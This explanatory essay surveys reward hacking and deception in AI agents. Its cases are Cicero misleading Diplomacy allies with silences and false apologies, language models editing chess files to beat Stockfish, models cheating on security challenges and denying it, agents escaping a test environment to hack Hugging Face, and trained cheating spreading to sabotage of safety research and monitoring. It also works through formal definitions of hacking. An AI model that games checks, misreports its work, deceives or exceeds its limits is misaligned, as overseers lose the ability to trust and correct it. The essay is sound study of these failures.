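Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero made its promise to England after arranging the attack with Germany. *We need to talk about Cicero* points out that the planner technically could have changed its plan after every message, but calls that an absurd way to think about deception. A person who changed their intentions that often would be an unreliable ally, even if they meant each statement when they made it.

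A simpler technical explanation is that the language model strayed from the plan and the filter missed it, as it missed about a third of contradictions in the test. England was misled in either case, and the messages alone aren't enough to tell which of these happened.

Cicero also made a false statement that had nothing to do with strategy. Its servers went down for ten minutes during a game, and when a player later asked where it had been, it replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. People often chat about their lives during online games, and the language model had learned to do the same. Brown and colleagues knew that it invented such details and blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", but a list can't cover every excuse a person might give.

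### How two honest filters can produce silence

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop Cicero, told Dharna and colleagues about a less obvious way it misled people. He noticed that it often stopped writing to players it was about to betray. It also sometimes failed to answer an ally who had rejected its proposal and made a counterproposal that was worse for Cicero.

The filter for strategic value helps explain this. It was meant to stop Cicero from revealing too much, just as a player of rock-paper-scissors shouldn't announce "rock". For each draft message, the software predicted how the recipient would respond and estimated Cicero's score if it went ahead with its plan. It could then reject the drafts that led to the lowest scores.

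Suppose Cicero is France and plans to invade England, and England asks whether the border is safe. The scores below are invented.

| Draft reply | England's likely response | Cicero's expected score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the attack | Defends the border | 0.15 | Rejected for its low value |
| Promises peace | Leaves the border open | 0.20 | Rejected for contradicting the plan |
| Changes the subject | Stays unsure | 0.18 | May be sent, if it makes sense |

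One filter removes truths that would hurt Cicero's position, and the other removes lies that would help it. If the language model doesn't produce an acceptable evasive reply, Cicero has nothing to send, and England may go on believing what Cicero said before it changed its plan. This can happen even when both filters work correctly and Cicero has said nothing false. Gwern, a writer quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, argues that honesty is a property of a whole system, so honest parts can still produce deceptive behaviour together. The NetHack agent's hallucinations similarly came from combining two rewards that didn't cause them separately.

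Zijlstra recalls that the value filter rejected all the honest drafts, which doesn't quite fit the published description. In that description, the filter compared eight drafts and removed the worst three, but only when the drafts' values differed enough (roughly 15% of the time). The other five could still be sent unless another filter stopped them.

Part of the silence may have come from the program that decided when Cicero wrote to other players. It had learned from human games, in which people also ignore unwelcome proposals. The researchers added a rule that made Cicero try to contact a player whenever its initial plan included supporting that player or attacking a common enemy with them, but they added no such rule for plans to attack the player. Cicero tried to write to everyone every turn for the first two years of a game. After that, it was less likely to write to an intended victim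 than to an intended ally.

The next turn, Cicero often wrote something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", and added that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes it learned this from human players, who often apologise this way after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well the first time, and many players went on cooperating with Cicero, which was now in a stronger position.

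This excuse was more than an omission, since Cicero's planner ran again after every message it received. The honesty check compared messages only with Cicero's planned moves, so it could miss a false apology about the previous turn. The value filter would, if anything, favour an apology that kept an ally friendly.

### Fair play or failed honesty?

Arguably, nothing went wrong. Diplomacy allows lying, its best players betray allies at the right moment, and anyone who joins a game accepts that risk. Cicero may even have lied less than the people it played. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on two dozen games between Cicero and people, some of them top players. Cicero won nearly all of them but was less deceptive and less persuasive than its human opponents.

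The main automatic measure counts broken commitments, where a player tells someone they will make a move and then leaves it out of their final orders. It doesn't require guessing what Cicero intended, so it also counts honest mistakes and unannounced changes of plan. The researchers also asked human players to mark messages they considered deceptive.

Cicero's messages may not have contributed much to its victories either. In 180 games between copies of Cicero, players using the most useful kind of communication gained only about 0.2 more supply centres than those sending random messages, a difference that could be due to chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. These games can't show how much a trusting human ally was worth, but they suggest that Cicero won mainly through good tactics.

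The case against Cicero rests on its designers' stated goals. Unlike the makers of a poker program, Meta's researchers wanted their agent to be honest, and they presented its honesty as an achievement. Answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, they said that Cicero might not follow through on a discussion but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), Jonathan May, one of Wongkamjan's co-authors, said of Cicero's messages, "It's not reflective of what it's actually doing."

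Much of the disagreement comes from the word "intentionally". Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in order to achieve something other than the truth. This definition doesn't require an AI to have beliefs or intentions, so even the robot hand that only appeared to grasp its object could count. Meta's researchers had in mind the narrower test of whether Cicero said one thing while planning another.

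Going quiet before an attack is normal in Diplomacy, and the designers deliberately allowed Cicero to keep secrets. Breaking promises is also normal in the game, but it is far from what most people would expect of an honest ally. The false apologies are the clearest failure, because they helped Cicero and its honesty rule did not cover them. The girlfriend message is harder to judge, because nobody wanted Cicero to invent a girlfriend, but the researchers did want players to think it was human, partly because players in an earlier experiment had tried to identify an AI so they could attack it.

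Cicero therefore belongs at Level 4, though it did little damage. Its honesty was partly a strategy for winning. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who worked on the project, said that Cicero got clearly better results when it was honest and worked with allies over the long term. The value filter worked against honesty when honesty stopped helping Cicero.

When Park and colleagues' survey appeared in a journal in May 2024, Meta did not contest the claim that Cicero had deceived people. According to an Agence France-Presse report in the Taipei Times (2024), the company called Cicero "purely a research project" whose models were trained only to play Diplomacy, and said it had no plans to use the work in its products. That answers the worry that Cicero might deceive customers, but not the question of whether the same methods would make a negotiating agent honest elsewhere.

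A stricter rule would require Cicero to keep a record of its promises and either honor them or say that its plans had changed. Raising the weight on past conversations from 0.003 to 0.03 would also help, because the betrayal in the earlier example would then have to gain more than eight percentage points. But an agent that can't abandon a bad agreement is easy to exploit, so the designers would probably have to accept some losses in exchange for honesty.

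### Other games that reward deception

Agents can mislead people without words. Meta's Diplodocus played a version of Diplomacy in which players can't send messages. In one game that Zijlstra recalls, it repeatedly ordered its units to support Zijlstra's. The support had no tactical purpose and looked like an offer of friendship. When Zijlstra began to cooperate and left a border somewhat exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, learned to send troops to one place as a distraction while preparing to attack another. Neither case is a Level 4 failure, since both games reward such tricks and nobody had asked these agents to avoid them.

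The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and others introduced in 2023, compares an agent's success in a game with the harm it causes along the way. It consists of 134 text adventures written by people, with more than half a million scenes in total. The player reads a passage, chooses what to do next and earns points for reaching goals. The researchers used a language model to label the scenes for behaviour such as deception, physical harm and seeking power, so the harm scores are only as accurate as those labels.

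Pan's team tested an agent trained by reinforcement learning to score points, as well as language models that simply read the text and chose what to do. Pursuing points somewhat conflicted with behaving well. Park and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that language models such as GPT-4 tend to lie and behave unethically to succeed in these games. Pan's team tried to steer the language models by telling them to act morally, and the trained agent by making it less likely to pick choices that another model judged harmful. Both methods reduced harm but did not eliminate it, and they generally lowered scores somewhat.

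More recent experiments use games built around lying. In Among Us, a few impostors secretly kill their crewmates, and the survivors discuss whom to throw out. *Contrastive representation learning for self-supervised deception detection in edge LLMs* reports that, in this game, language models trained with reinforcement learning are good at deceiving but worse at detecting deception. Their training covered general skills rather than Among Us, so the result doesn't show that a game's reward taught them to lie. General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training, and they too make promises, scheme and betray one another.

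*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022) studied Diplomacy agents that proposed joint plans to each other in a simple formal language. Agents that broke their agreements gained an advantage over those that kept them, but this advantage was much smaller when the other agents punished anyone who had broken an agreement. Cicero exchanged no messages in self-play, so it made no promises there that a copy of itself could punish it for breaking.

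## Chess-playing language models that cheat

Cicero misled its allies, which the rules of Diplomacy allow, but some language models have broken the rules of chess. In early 2025, Bondarenko and three co-authors from Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, told seven language models to win against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. None of the models could outplay it, and two tried to tamper with the game instead. The models know the rules of chess, so this is a Level 4 failure.

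### The experiment

Each model typed its moves as commands on a computer that also held the game's files. Before acting, the model could reason in a scratchpad, a text box that the researchers could read. TIME, which saw the study before publication, reported that the researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model between 10 January and 13 February.

OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of trials, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 11%. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6% of its trials. In one game it was losing, it wrote that it needed a completely new approach and that its task was "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the stored position of the pieces to put itself far ahead, and Stockfish resigned. o1-preview had explicitly distinguished a fair win from an unfair one, which the evolved agent that triggered a bug in Q*bert could not have done.

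The other five models never tried to cheat unless the researchers hinted at it. Two older ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did try when given hints. Testing with hints shows whether a model can cheat and will go along with the suggestion. How often it turns to cheating without hints is closer to what an ordinary user would encounter.

The percentages are approximate. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director and a co-author, told TIME that companies often change their models without telling users. o1-preview cheated more often in preliminary tests, which the researchers left out of their results. The rate later dropped, possibly because OpenAI had tightened its safeguards. R1 became so popular during the experiment that its service was unstable, so the researchers couldn't give it as much time to think as o1-preview had. They probably underestimated how often R1 could succeed.

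Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, these models received no reward for winning. Their developers had already trained them, and the games did not change them further. The cause of the cheating must therefore lie in the instructions, the earlier training, or both.

### Did the instructions invite it?

A sceptic could blame the cheating on how the experiment was set up. The researchers told the models to win, encouraged them to look around the computer, gave them an opponent they couldn't beat, and didn't forbid tampering. A computer security expert might have taken the exercise for a hacking puzzle in which altering the files was the intended solution.

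*Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, an independent rerun of the experiment, tested this by adding one sentence to the instructions. Another language model then classified each record by whether the player had tried to cheat, had only planned or hinted at it, or had done neither. The rerun included o3, a later OpenAI model that Palisade's first experiment had not covered.

| Added sentence | o3 tried to cheat | o3 only planned or hinted | o1-preview tried to cheat | o1-preview only planned or hinted |
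|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| Win at all costs | 76% | 22% | 41% | 39% |
| Don't modify the board | 25% | 40% | 4% | 13% |
| Don't manipulate the environment | 16% | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Don't cheat | 12% | 24% | 0% | 0% |

The sceptic is right about most of the cheating, since a polite request not to cheat eliminated all of o1-preview's attempts and five-sixths of o3's. But o3 still tried to cheat in 12% of games after this request, and ambiguous instructions can't excuse those attempts. They were also more decisive; o3's attempts under the two narrower prohibitions were hesitant and often more elaborate.

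The rerun also included three Claude models with the same access to the files. None of them tried to cheat under the original instructions, so the setting alone doesn't make a model cheat. When told to win at all costs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to cheat in 4% of games. Claude Opus 4 never tried, though it at least hinted at the possibility in 27% of games.

A request not to cheat doesn't always work as well as it did in chess. In the rerun, models also had to plan how to speed up a program that trains a language model. With the basic instructions, o3 proposed a cheat in 98% of runs, such as copying a finished model instead of training one. It still proposed one in almost all runs under most of the other wordings, including the request not to cheat.

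*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a larger test by the security company Dreadnode, which gave 22 models 23 computer security challenges. In each challenge, a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. Some models found the string by searching the internet for a published solution or reading the test's own files. Telling them to solve the challenge legitimately did not stop this. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Some of the cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's software, so forbidding one method may partly redirect a model to another.

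### Owning up

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic all tried to cheat on security challenges with explicit limits, for instance by attacking computers outside the exercise. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit it when asked. Reading the models' written reasoning didn't expose every case.

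A false denial may count as deception, the other half of the Level 4 test. But a model may also deny cheating because its reasoning never identified the shortcut as cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes Thaman's finding that 72% of the cheating episodes included an explicit justification, which suggests that models often treat an exploit as legitimate problem-solving. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), the institute itself warns that cheating doesn't show a human-like intention to deceive.

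Asking the model whether it followed the rules is not a reliable check for a user, whether a false answer is an honest mistake or a lie.

### How training could teach a model to cheat

The two models that cheated unprompted in Palisade's experiment were among the first language models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. These "reasoning models" write out their working before they answer. In training, a model attempts maths and programming problems, and software rewards the attempts that pass its checks. Ladish's explanation for the cheating is that when developers reward models for solving difficult challenges, "you train them to be relentless".

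Passing the check is a proxy for solving the problem. If software tests a program on five inputs, a model can pass by writing code that recognises those inputs and returns the expected answers. How much this matters depends on how often the model can solve the problem properly. Suppose the model tries a cheat that works in 10 of every 1,000 attempts, however hard the problem is.

| Problem | Honest solutions per 1,000 attempts | Successful cheats per 1,000 attempts | Share of rewarded attempts that are cheats |
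|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Hard | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| Nearly impossible | 1 | 10 | 91% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds more generally. Training mostly strengthens honest work on easy problems, but on nearly impossible ones it strengthens almost only cheating, even though the model cheats no more often on them at the start. Winning against Stockfish belongs in the bottom row. A model trained on many such problems may have learned to look for a loophole whenever honest methods fail.

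### Before and after reward training

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) ran the best public test of this explanation in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, a sales assistant could reach its quarterly quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing, and it knew the checking software would check only the format of its answer. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the checking code and then made up a summary of the missing article.

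The researchers compared four pairs of models whose weights are public. The second model in each pair was the first after further training that included reinforcement learning. In all four pairs, the second model cheated more often, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. If the first model cheated in 10% of runs, for example, a 32% increase would raise the rate to 13.2% and a 170% increase would raise it to 27%.

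The increase averaged 301% in programming tasks and 43% in the others. Much of what such models practise during training is programming, so this fits the idea that they learned to cheat there. More direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code to fit particular tests partly because its training had rewarded this. But cheating also rose in most of the settings unrelated to programming.

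The comparison is harder to interpret because reward training changes several things at once. It makes models more capable, and some of the models without this training made too little progress on the article task to have a chance to cheat. It also teaches most models to reason at length. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had no access to the training records of the leading commercial models, so they could not tell how much of those models' cheating came from being rewarded for cheating during training and how much came from a general style of reasoning.

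The two versions of OLMo 3, an open model, help to separate these effects because both reason at length. The first had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of R1 and QwQ-32B. This pair had the smallest increase, 32%, which could mean that reward training adds fairly little once a model can reason. But R1 and QwQ-32B were themselves reward-trained, so the first OLMo may have picked up some of their cheating along with their reasoning. The 32% would then underestimate the effect of reward training.

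Longer reasoning seems to have a small effect of its own. The researchers gave six commercial models a low and then a high allowance for reasoning, and all six cheated more often with the high one. For three of them, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced its cheating. The two Claude models cheated at least as often with reasoning switched off as at any other reasoning level, so cheating doesn't always require a written plan.

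Letting models give up on an impossible task can reduce cheating. In three of the settings, the researchers told models that they could skip the faulty task or stop without submitting anything. This strongly reduced cheating by models from OpenAI and xAI, but made little difference to the others or slightly increased their cheating. In the article task, it brought the cheating rate below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which cheated 7% of the time. Forbidding the specific exploit by name lowered the rate for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. Developers can rarely do this because they would need to know every exploit in advance.

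### Pleasing the grader

As well as particular tricks, training might teach a model the broader habit of working out what its grader (whatever scores its answers in training) will reward and doing that, even when the user wants something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this with CoinRun, where running right and seeking the coin earned the same reward in training. Similarly, a model that aims for a high score and one that aims to do the task give the same answers as long as the grader rewards good work.

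In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found an equivalent of moving the coin for language models. Meinke (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes the method:

1. The researchers write documents claiming that the grader rewards a certain behaviour, one that users or developers don't want.
2. They train the model on these documents until it treats the claim as true.
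3. They set the model a task and record whether it does what the grader supposedly rewards or what the users or developers want.

Researchers can measure how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader by giving different copies of the model opposite beliefs. If the copies behave alike, the grader's preferences are not affecting the model's behaviour.

They applied this to copies of o3 saved partway through a training run that was meant only to make it more capable. On both programming tasks and tests of good conduct, these copies often followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. In gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader's preferred behaviour rose from 33% to 86% after the researchers trained it to cheat.

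This is stronger evidence than a chess game, because the model's behaviour changed when the researchers changed only what it believed about the grader. It doesn't show how the released o3 would have done on the same test, since the saved copies had received no safety training. The 86% figure comes from a model the researchers deliberately trained to cheat.

The results also don't show why the model behaves this way. It might seek a high score for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding being changed by further training. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* calls the second possibility far more concerning and acknowledges that the experiments fit both. The model's written reasoning may not settle the question, because it can mention the grader without explaining why the model is trying to satisfy it.

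### Cheating rates at the end of 2026

Some of the newest models rarely cheat in tests. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of how models behave, and one of its tests measures how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. The figures below for GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Gemini 4 models come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The other three come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the same test.

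| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Reward training therefore doesn't necessarily make a model cheat often. The UK institute likewise concluded that cheating depends heavily on the particular training methods, including those meant to make a model behave well, and not just on how capable the model is. In NetHack, too, the agent needed skill to exploit the Oracle check, but a skilled agent did not always do so.

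The cheating rates of o3 at chess (72%) and GPT-6.2 Astra on Gray Swan's test (0.8%) come from tests too different to show a ninetyfold improvement. The chess-playing models faced an unbeatable opponent, while Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios across 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space on a shared system. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan counts this as cheating because the agent crossed a boundary, though many people would call it carelessness.

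Other tests use narrower definitions. The US standards agency, NIST, looked for models that had solved security challenges by finding the solution online. On 40 challenges from the Cybench collection, it found three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models it checked. Kouremetis puts this at 0.3% of the records and contrasts it with the 37.1% in Dreadnode's test, though the two percentages are of different totals, as the next table shows.

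| Test | What counts | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's chess games | Trying to tamper with the game | All trials | 0% to 37% without hints |
| NIST | Solving a challenge with an answer found online | All records | 0.3% |
| Dreadnode | Passing a challenge by cheating | Passes only | 37.1% |
| UK AI Security Institute | Trying to break the rules or exceed the limits | All runs | 7.8% to 14.1% |
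| Gray Swan | Cheating or crossing a boundary | Runs, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8% |

A cheating rate depends on which runs are counted in the total. In Dreadnode's test, models given the basic instructions passed 41.5% of the challenges, and 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Successful cheats therefore made up about 15% of all runs (0.371 × 0.415), less than half the rate among passes. The study's overall cheating rate for the same models and challenges was 33.0%, presumably because it includes attempts that failed.

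An average cheating rate also doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first has a specific fault that its developer could look for and a user could avoid, while the second might cheat anywhere. Fable 5.2's score of 4.1% is compatible with either pattern.

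Measured rates also depend on who or what detects the cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable. When cheating is rare, even a few errors can distort the measured rate. Suppose a model cheats in 1% of runs, and the judge catches every case but also wrongly flags 2% of the honest runs. The measured rate is then 1% + 0.02 × 99%, or about 3%, three times the real one. To avoid such errors, Efroni plants a loophole in each task so that software can detect whether a model has used it. This makes the count reliable for the planted loopholes, but a model may find others.

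The last difficulty is that a model may recognise a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a few runs in which a model wrote that it might be being tested. They treat this as a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, and companies publish only part of their models' reasoning. Suppose a model cheats in 20% of real tasks but only 1% of the tasks it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 90% of tests. Its measured cheating rate would be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions, about its own results, that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

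Comparisons within one test are safer, because every model faces the same tasks and the same judge. Small errors in judging can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, so GPT-6.2 Astra very probably cheats less than Gemini 3.8 Flash on tasks like these. The test doesn't measure how often either model cheats in everyday use. A test designed to tempt models should produce more cheating than ordinary work does, but a model that recognises the test may cheat less.

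### From small cheats to worse conduct

Cheating at chess harms nobody, but a model that learns to cheat on tasks like this may also behave badly elsewhere. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite two sets of experiments from 2025, neither mainly about games, as evidence that rewarding certain cheats can have this effect. Monte MacDiarmid led one set and Mia Taylor led the other.

MacDiarmid's team used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that they could pass by cheating. As expected, the models learned to cheat on almost all the tasks. They also began to sabotage AI safety research, disrupt the software that monitored them, and pretend to share their developers' aims, although nobody had rewarded them for this. Two ordinary Claude models did none of these things in the same tests.

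The team's most surprising remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable there. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. A likely reason is that rewarding a model for cheating when it knows it shouldn't also strengthens a general disregard for what people want, while a model with permission can earn the same reward by following instructions. The chess results make this plausible, since o1-preview tried to cheat in 41% of games when told to win at all costs and in none when asked not to cheat. But the remedy doesn't stop the cheating, so developers still have to fix the faulty tasks.

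Taylor's team found that training on cheats in harmless tasks also led to broader misbehaviour. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues list this study among those with toy-like, unrealistic tasks, which makes it weaker evidence about commercial models. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tested whether minor cheating spreads to serious cheating, using 8,993 tasks written by a language model. After training on cheats that would do minor harm, a model cheated successfully far more often on tasks where cheating would do serious harm. This result is weaker evidence about other kinds of misconduct.

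Not every training run has this result. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* quotes researchers who checked a model that often reasoned about how it would be graded. They ran some of the tests that MacDiarmid's team had used and found no misconduct. But successful cheating had stayed very rare throughout that training, so the model had little to generalise from. The result suggests that thinking about the grader is not harmful by itself, and it doesn't contradict the findings on models that cheated constantly.

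Cheating can do damage even if it doesn't spread to anything else. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their controlled environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers.

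## What the failures share and where they differ

The table compares the nine main cases, in order of severity.

| Case | What training rewarded | What the designers wanted | Where the gap lay | How people noticed | What fixed it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon | Screens unlike earlier ones | Exploring the map | Animated water and flowers | Looking at where the agent was stuck | A higher novelty threshold | 1 |
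| Boat race | Points for hitting targets | Finishing the race | A lagoon where targets reappear | Watching it play | No reported fix | 2 |
| Hide-and-seek | Staying hidden, or seeing a hider | The same, with realistic physics | Faults in the simulated physics | Watching recordings | Walls and penalties for running away; no reported fix for box riding | 2 |
| NetHack | Standing beside the Oracle's symbol, plus promising messages | Reaching the Oracle | Hallucinated monsters | Examining successful games | A stricter check, or a reworded prompt | 2–3 |
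| Atari with human judges | A reward model's predictions | Good play | Behaviour missing from the judged clips | Comparing predictions with the hidden score | New comparisons during training | 3 |
| CoinRun | Reaching the coin | Reaching the coin | Levels with the coin in a new place | Moving the coin | Moving it in some training levels | 3 |
| KataGo | Beating copies of itself | Beating any opponent | Ring-shaped groups | Training an attacker | No lasting fix | 3 |
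| Cicero | A high score, with messages that match the current plan | Winning as an honest ally | Changed plans, silences and excuses | Reading transcripts and playing with it | No reported fix | 4 |
| Chess-playing language models | Probably passing automatic checks | Winning by playing chess | Game files that the model could edit | Reading logs of the games | For some models, a request not to cheat | 4 |

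Most of these proxies were reasonable choices. People who explore Pokémon Red see new screens because they reach new places, and people who play CoastRunners hit targets on their way to the finish. As long as an agent plays in roughly this way, its reward rises with its progress. But training reinforces any behaviour that earns reward, whether or not it makes progress. The agent therefore spends more and more time in situations where the proxy gives too much reward, such as the lagoon in CoastRunners. Checking the proxy against ordinary play would not test it on the behaviour the agent eventually learns.

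### Where the pattern breaks down

This account doesn't fit CoinRun, where the reward was correct and the researchers, not training, put the agent in unfamiliar situations. Nobody chose or rewarded "going right", and calling it the proxy would reduce the account to saying that two things that go together in training may separate later, which is true of all learning. The distinction matters in practice because no improvement to the reward would have helped the CoinRun agent, while training on a few more varied levels did.

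The boat and KataGo failed for opposite reasons. Training led the boat to the one place where its score was misleading, but KataGo's training almost never included the rings of stones, so it remained weak against them. More training of the same kind would have made the boat better at circling and left KataGo about as weak against rings as before.

The chess case fits only if the models' earlier training rewarded them for fooling automatic checks, which is an inference, though a well-supported one.

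### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. Write J₁(π) for the average return of a policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its average return under another. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that:

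J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement by one measure and makes things worse by the other. If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable. Suppose a boat has only three policies:

| Policy | True value | Proxy value |
|---|---|---|
| A: drift | 0 | 0 |
| B: race | 5 | 5 |
| C: circle | 1 | 6 |

Moving from A to B raises both the proxy and the true value by 5, so a designer watching this stage of training would trust the proxy. Moving from B to C raises the proxy by 1 but lowers the true value by 4, so the proxy and the true reward are a hackable pair, which they would not be without C.

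A natural fix is to lower C's proxy value to 5, so that the proxy no longer ranks circling above racing. This formally works if these are the only three policies, because a tie is not a reversal. But suppose the boat can also toss a weighted coin at the start, racing with 90% probability and drifting otherwise. This mixture is worth 4.5 by both measures. The proxy ranks C above it, although C's true value is only 1, so allowing intermediate policies creates a new reversal.

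Skalse and colleagues' main theorem extends this to policies that have a fixed probability for each action in each state. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable. It also requires the set of policies to contain an "open set", such as a policy that sometimes takes every action, together with all policies whose probabilities are close enough to its own. Under these conditions:

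*If two reward functions are unhackable on the set, and neither gives every policy in it the same value, then they rank all the policies in the set identically.*

The proof starts from how a policy's return is calculated. Each state-action pair's reward is multiplied by how often the pair occurs, with later visits counting for less, and the results are added up. Each reward function therefore acts like a slope with constant steepness and direction over the space of possible visit frequencies. If two slopes face different directions, some step always goes up one and down the other. Only slopes facing the same way avoid this, and their reward functions rank all policies identically.

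The set of all policies meets the condition, and so does the set of policies whose proxy return is within some fixed distance of the best. Ignoring agents that do badly on the proxy therefore doesn't help. Considering only nearly deterministic agents doesn't help either.

With a finite list of policies, a proxy can be both simpler than the true reward and unhackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Leaving rooms out is safe here only if together they are worth no more than any single room the proxy rewards.

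The theorem shows that a reversal exists, but not that training will find it. The definition also treats all reversals alike. A proxy that slightly misranks two excellent policies is as hackable as the boat's score, and so is one that overlooks a policy nobody would find by chance. For the latter, Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. The definition doesn't cover the CoinRun failure, because in CoinRun the proxy and true reward are the same function, which makes the proxy unhackable.

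### Correlation under ordinary play

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to the pattern in the table. The definition uses a reference policy, such as typical human play, as a baseline. A proxy reward must correlate positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy does.

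Whether a behavior counts as hacking depends on the reference policy. In the boat example, circling has a true value of 1, so it counts as hacking relative to racing (true value 5) but not relative to drifting (true value 0).

A high correlation between the proxy and true reward does little to prevent these failures. Suppose human play visits 1,000 situations equally often. In 500 of them, the proxy and true reward are both 1, and in 499 they are both 0. In the last one, a lagoon, the proxy is 1 but the true reward is 0. The correlation is 0.998, yet an agent that never leaves the lagoon earns the maximum proxy reward and no true reward.

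Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to make the agent pay for straying from the reference policy. It maximises:

average proxy reward − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy, and χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the agent's visits depart from the reference policy's. To calculate χ², we divide the agent's frequency for each situation and action by the reference policy's, average these ratios over the agent's visits, and subtract 1. An agent that always stays in the lagoon, which human play visits one time in 1,000, has a χ² of 1,000 − 1 = 999.

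| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward | Penalty | Proxy minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human play | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Only the 500 good situations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Only the lagoon | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The penalty distinguishes the last two policies where the proxy alone can't, because one of them spends much of its time on something people rarely do. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if an agent has a higher value in the last column than the reference policy, its true reward is also higher, provided the agent does nothing that the reference policy never does.

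Chatbot developers already use a related penalty, but it compares the probabilities of individual actions, so it can miss small changes that add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, an agent that gave slightly less insulin each time had almost the same action probabilities as the reference policy, yet drove the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

The researchers tested both penalties in several settings where the proxy was known to cause trouble. In one small game, a robot should water tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes them all look watered. Hallucination similarly made monsters look like the Oracle. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

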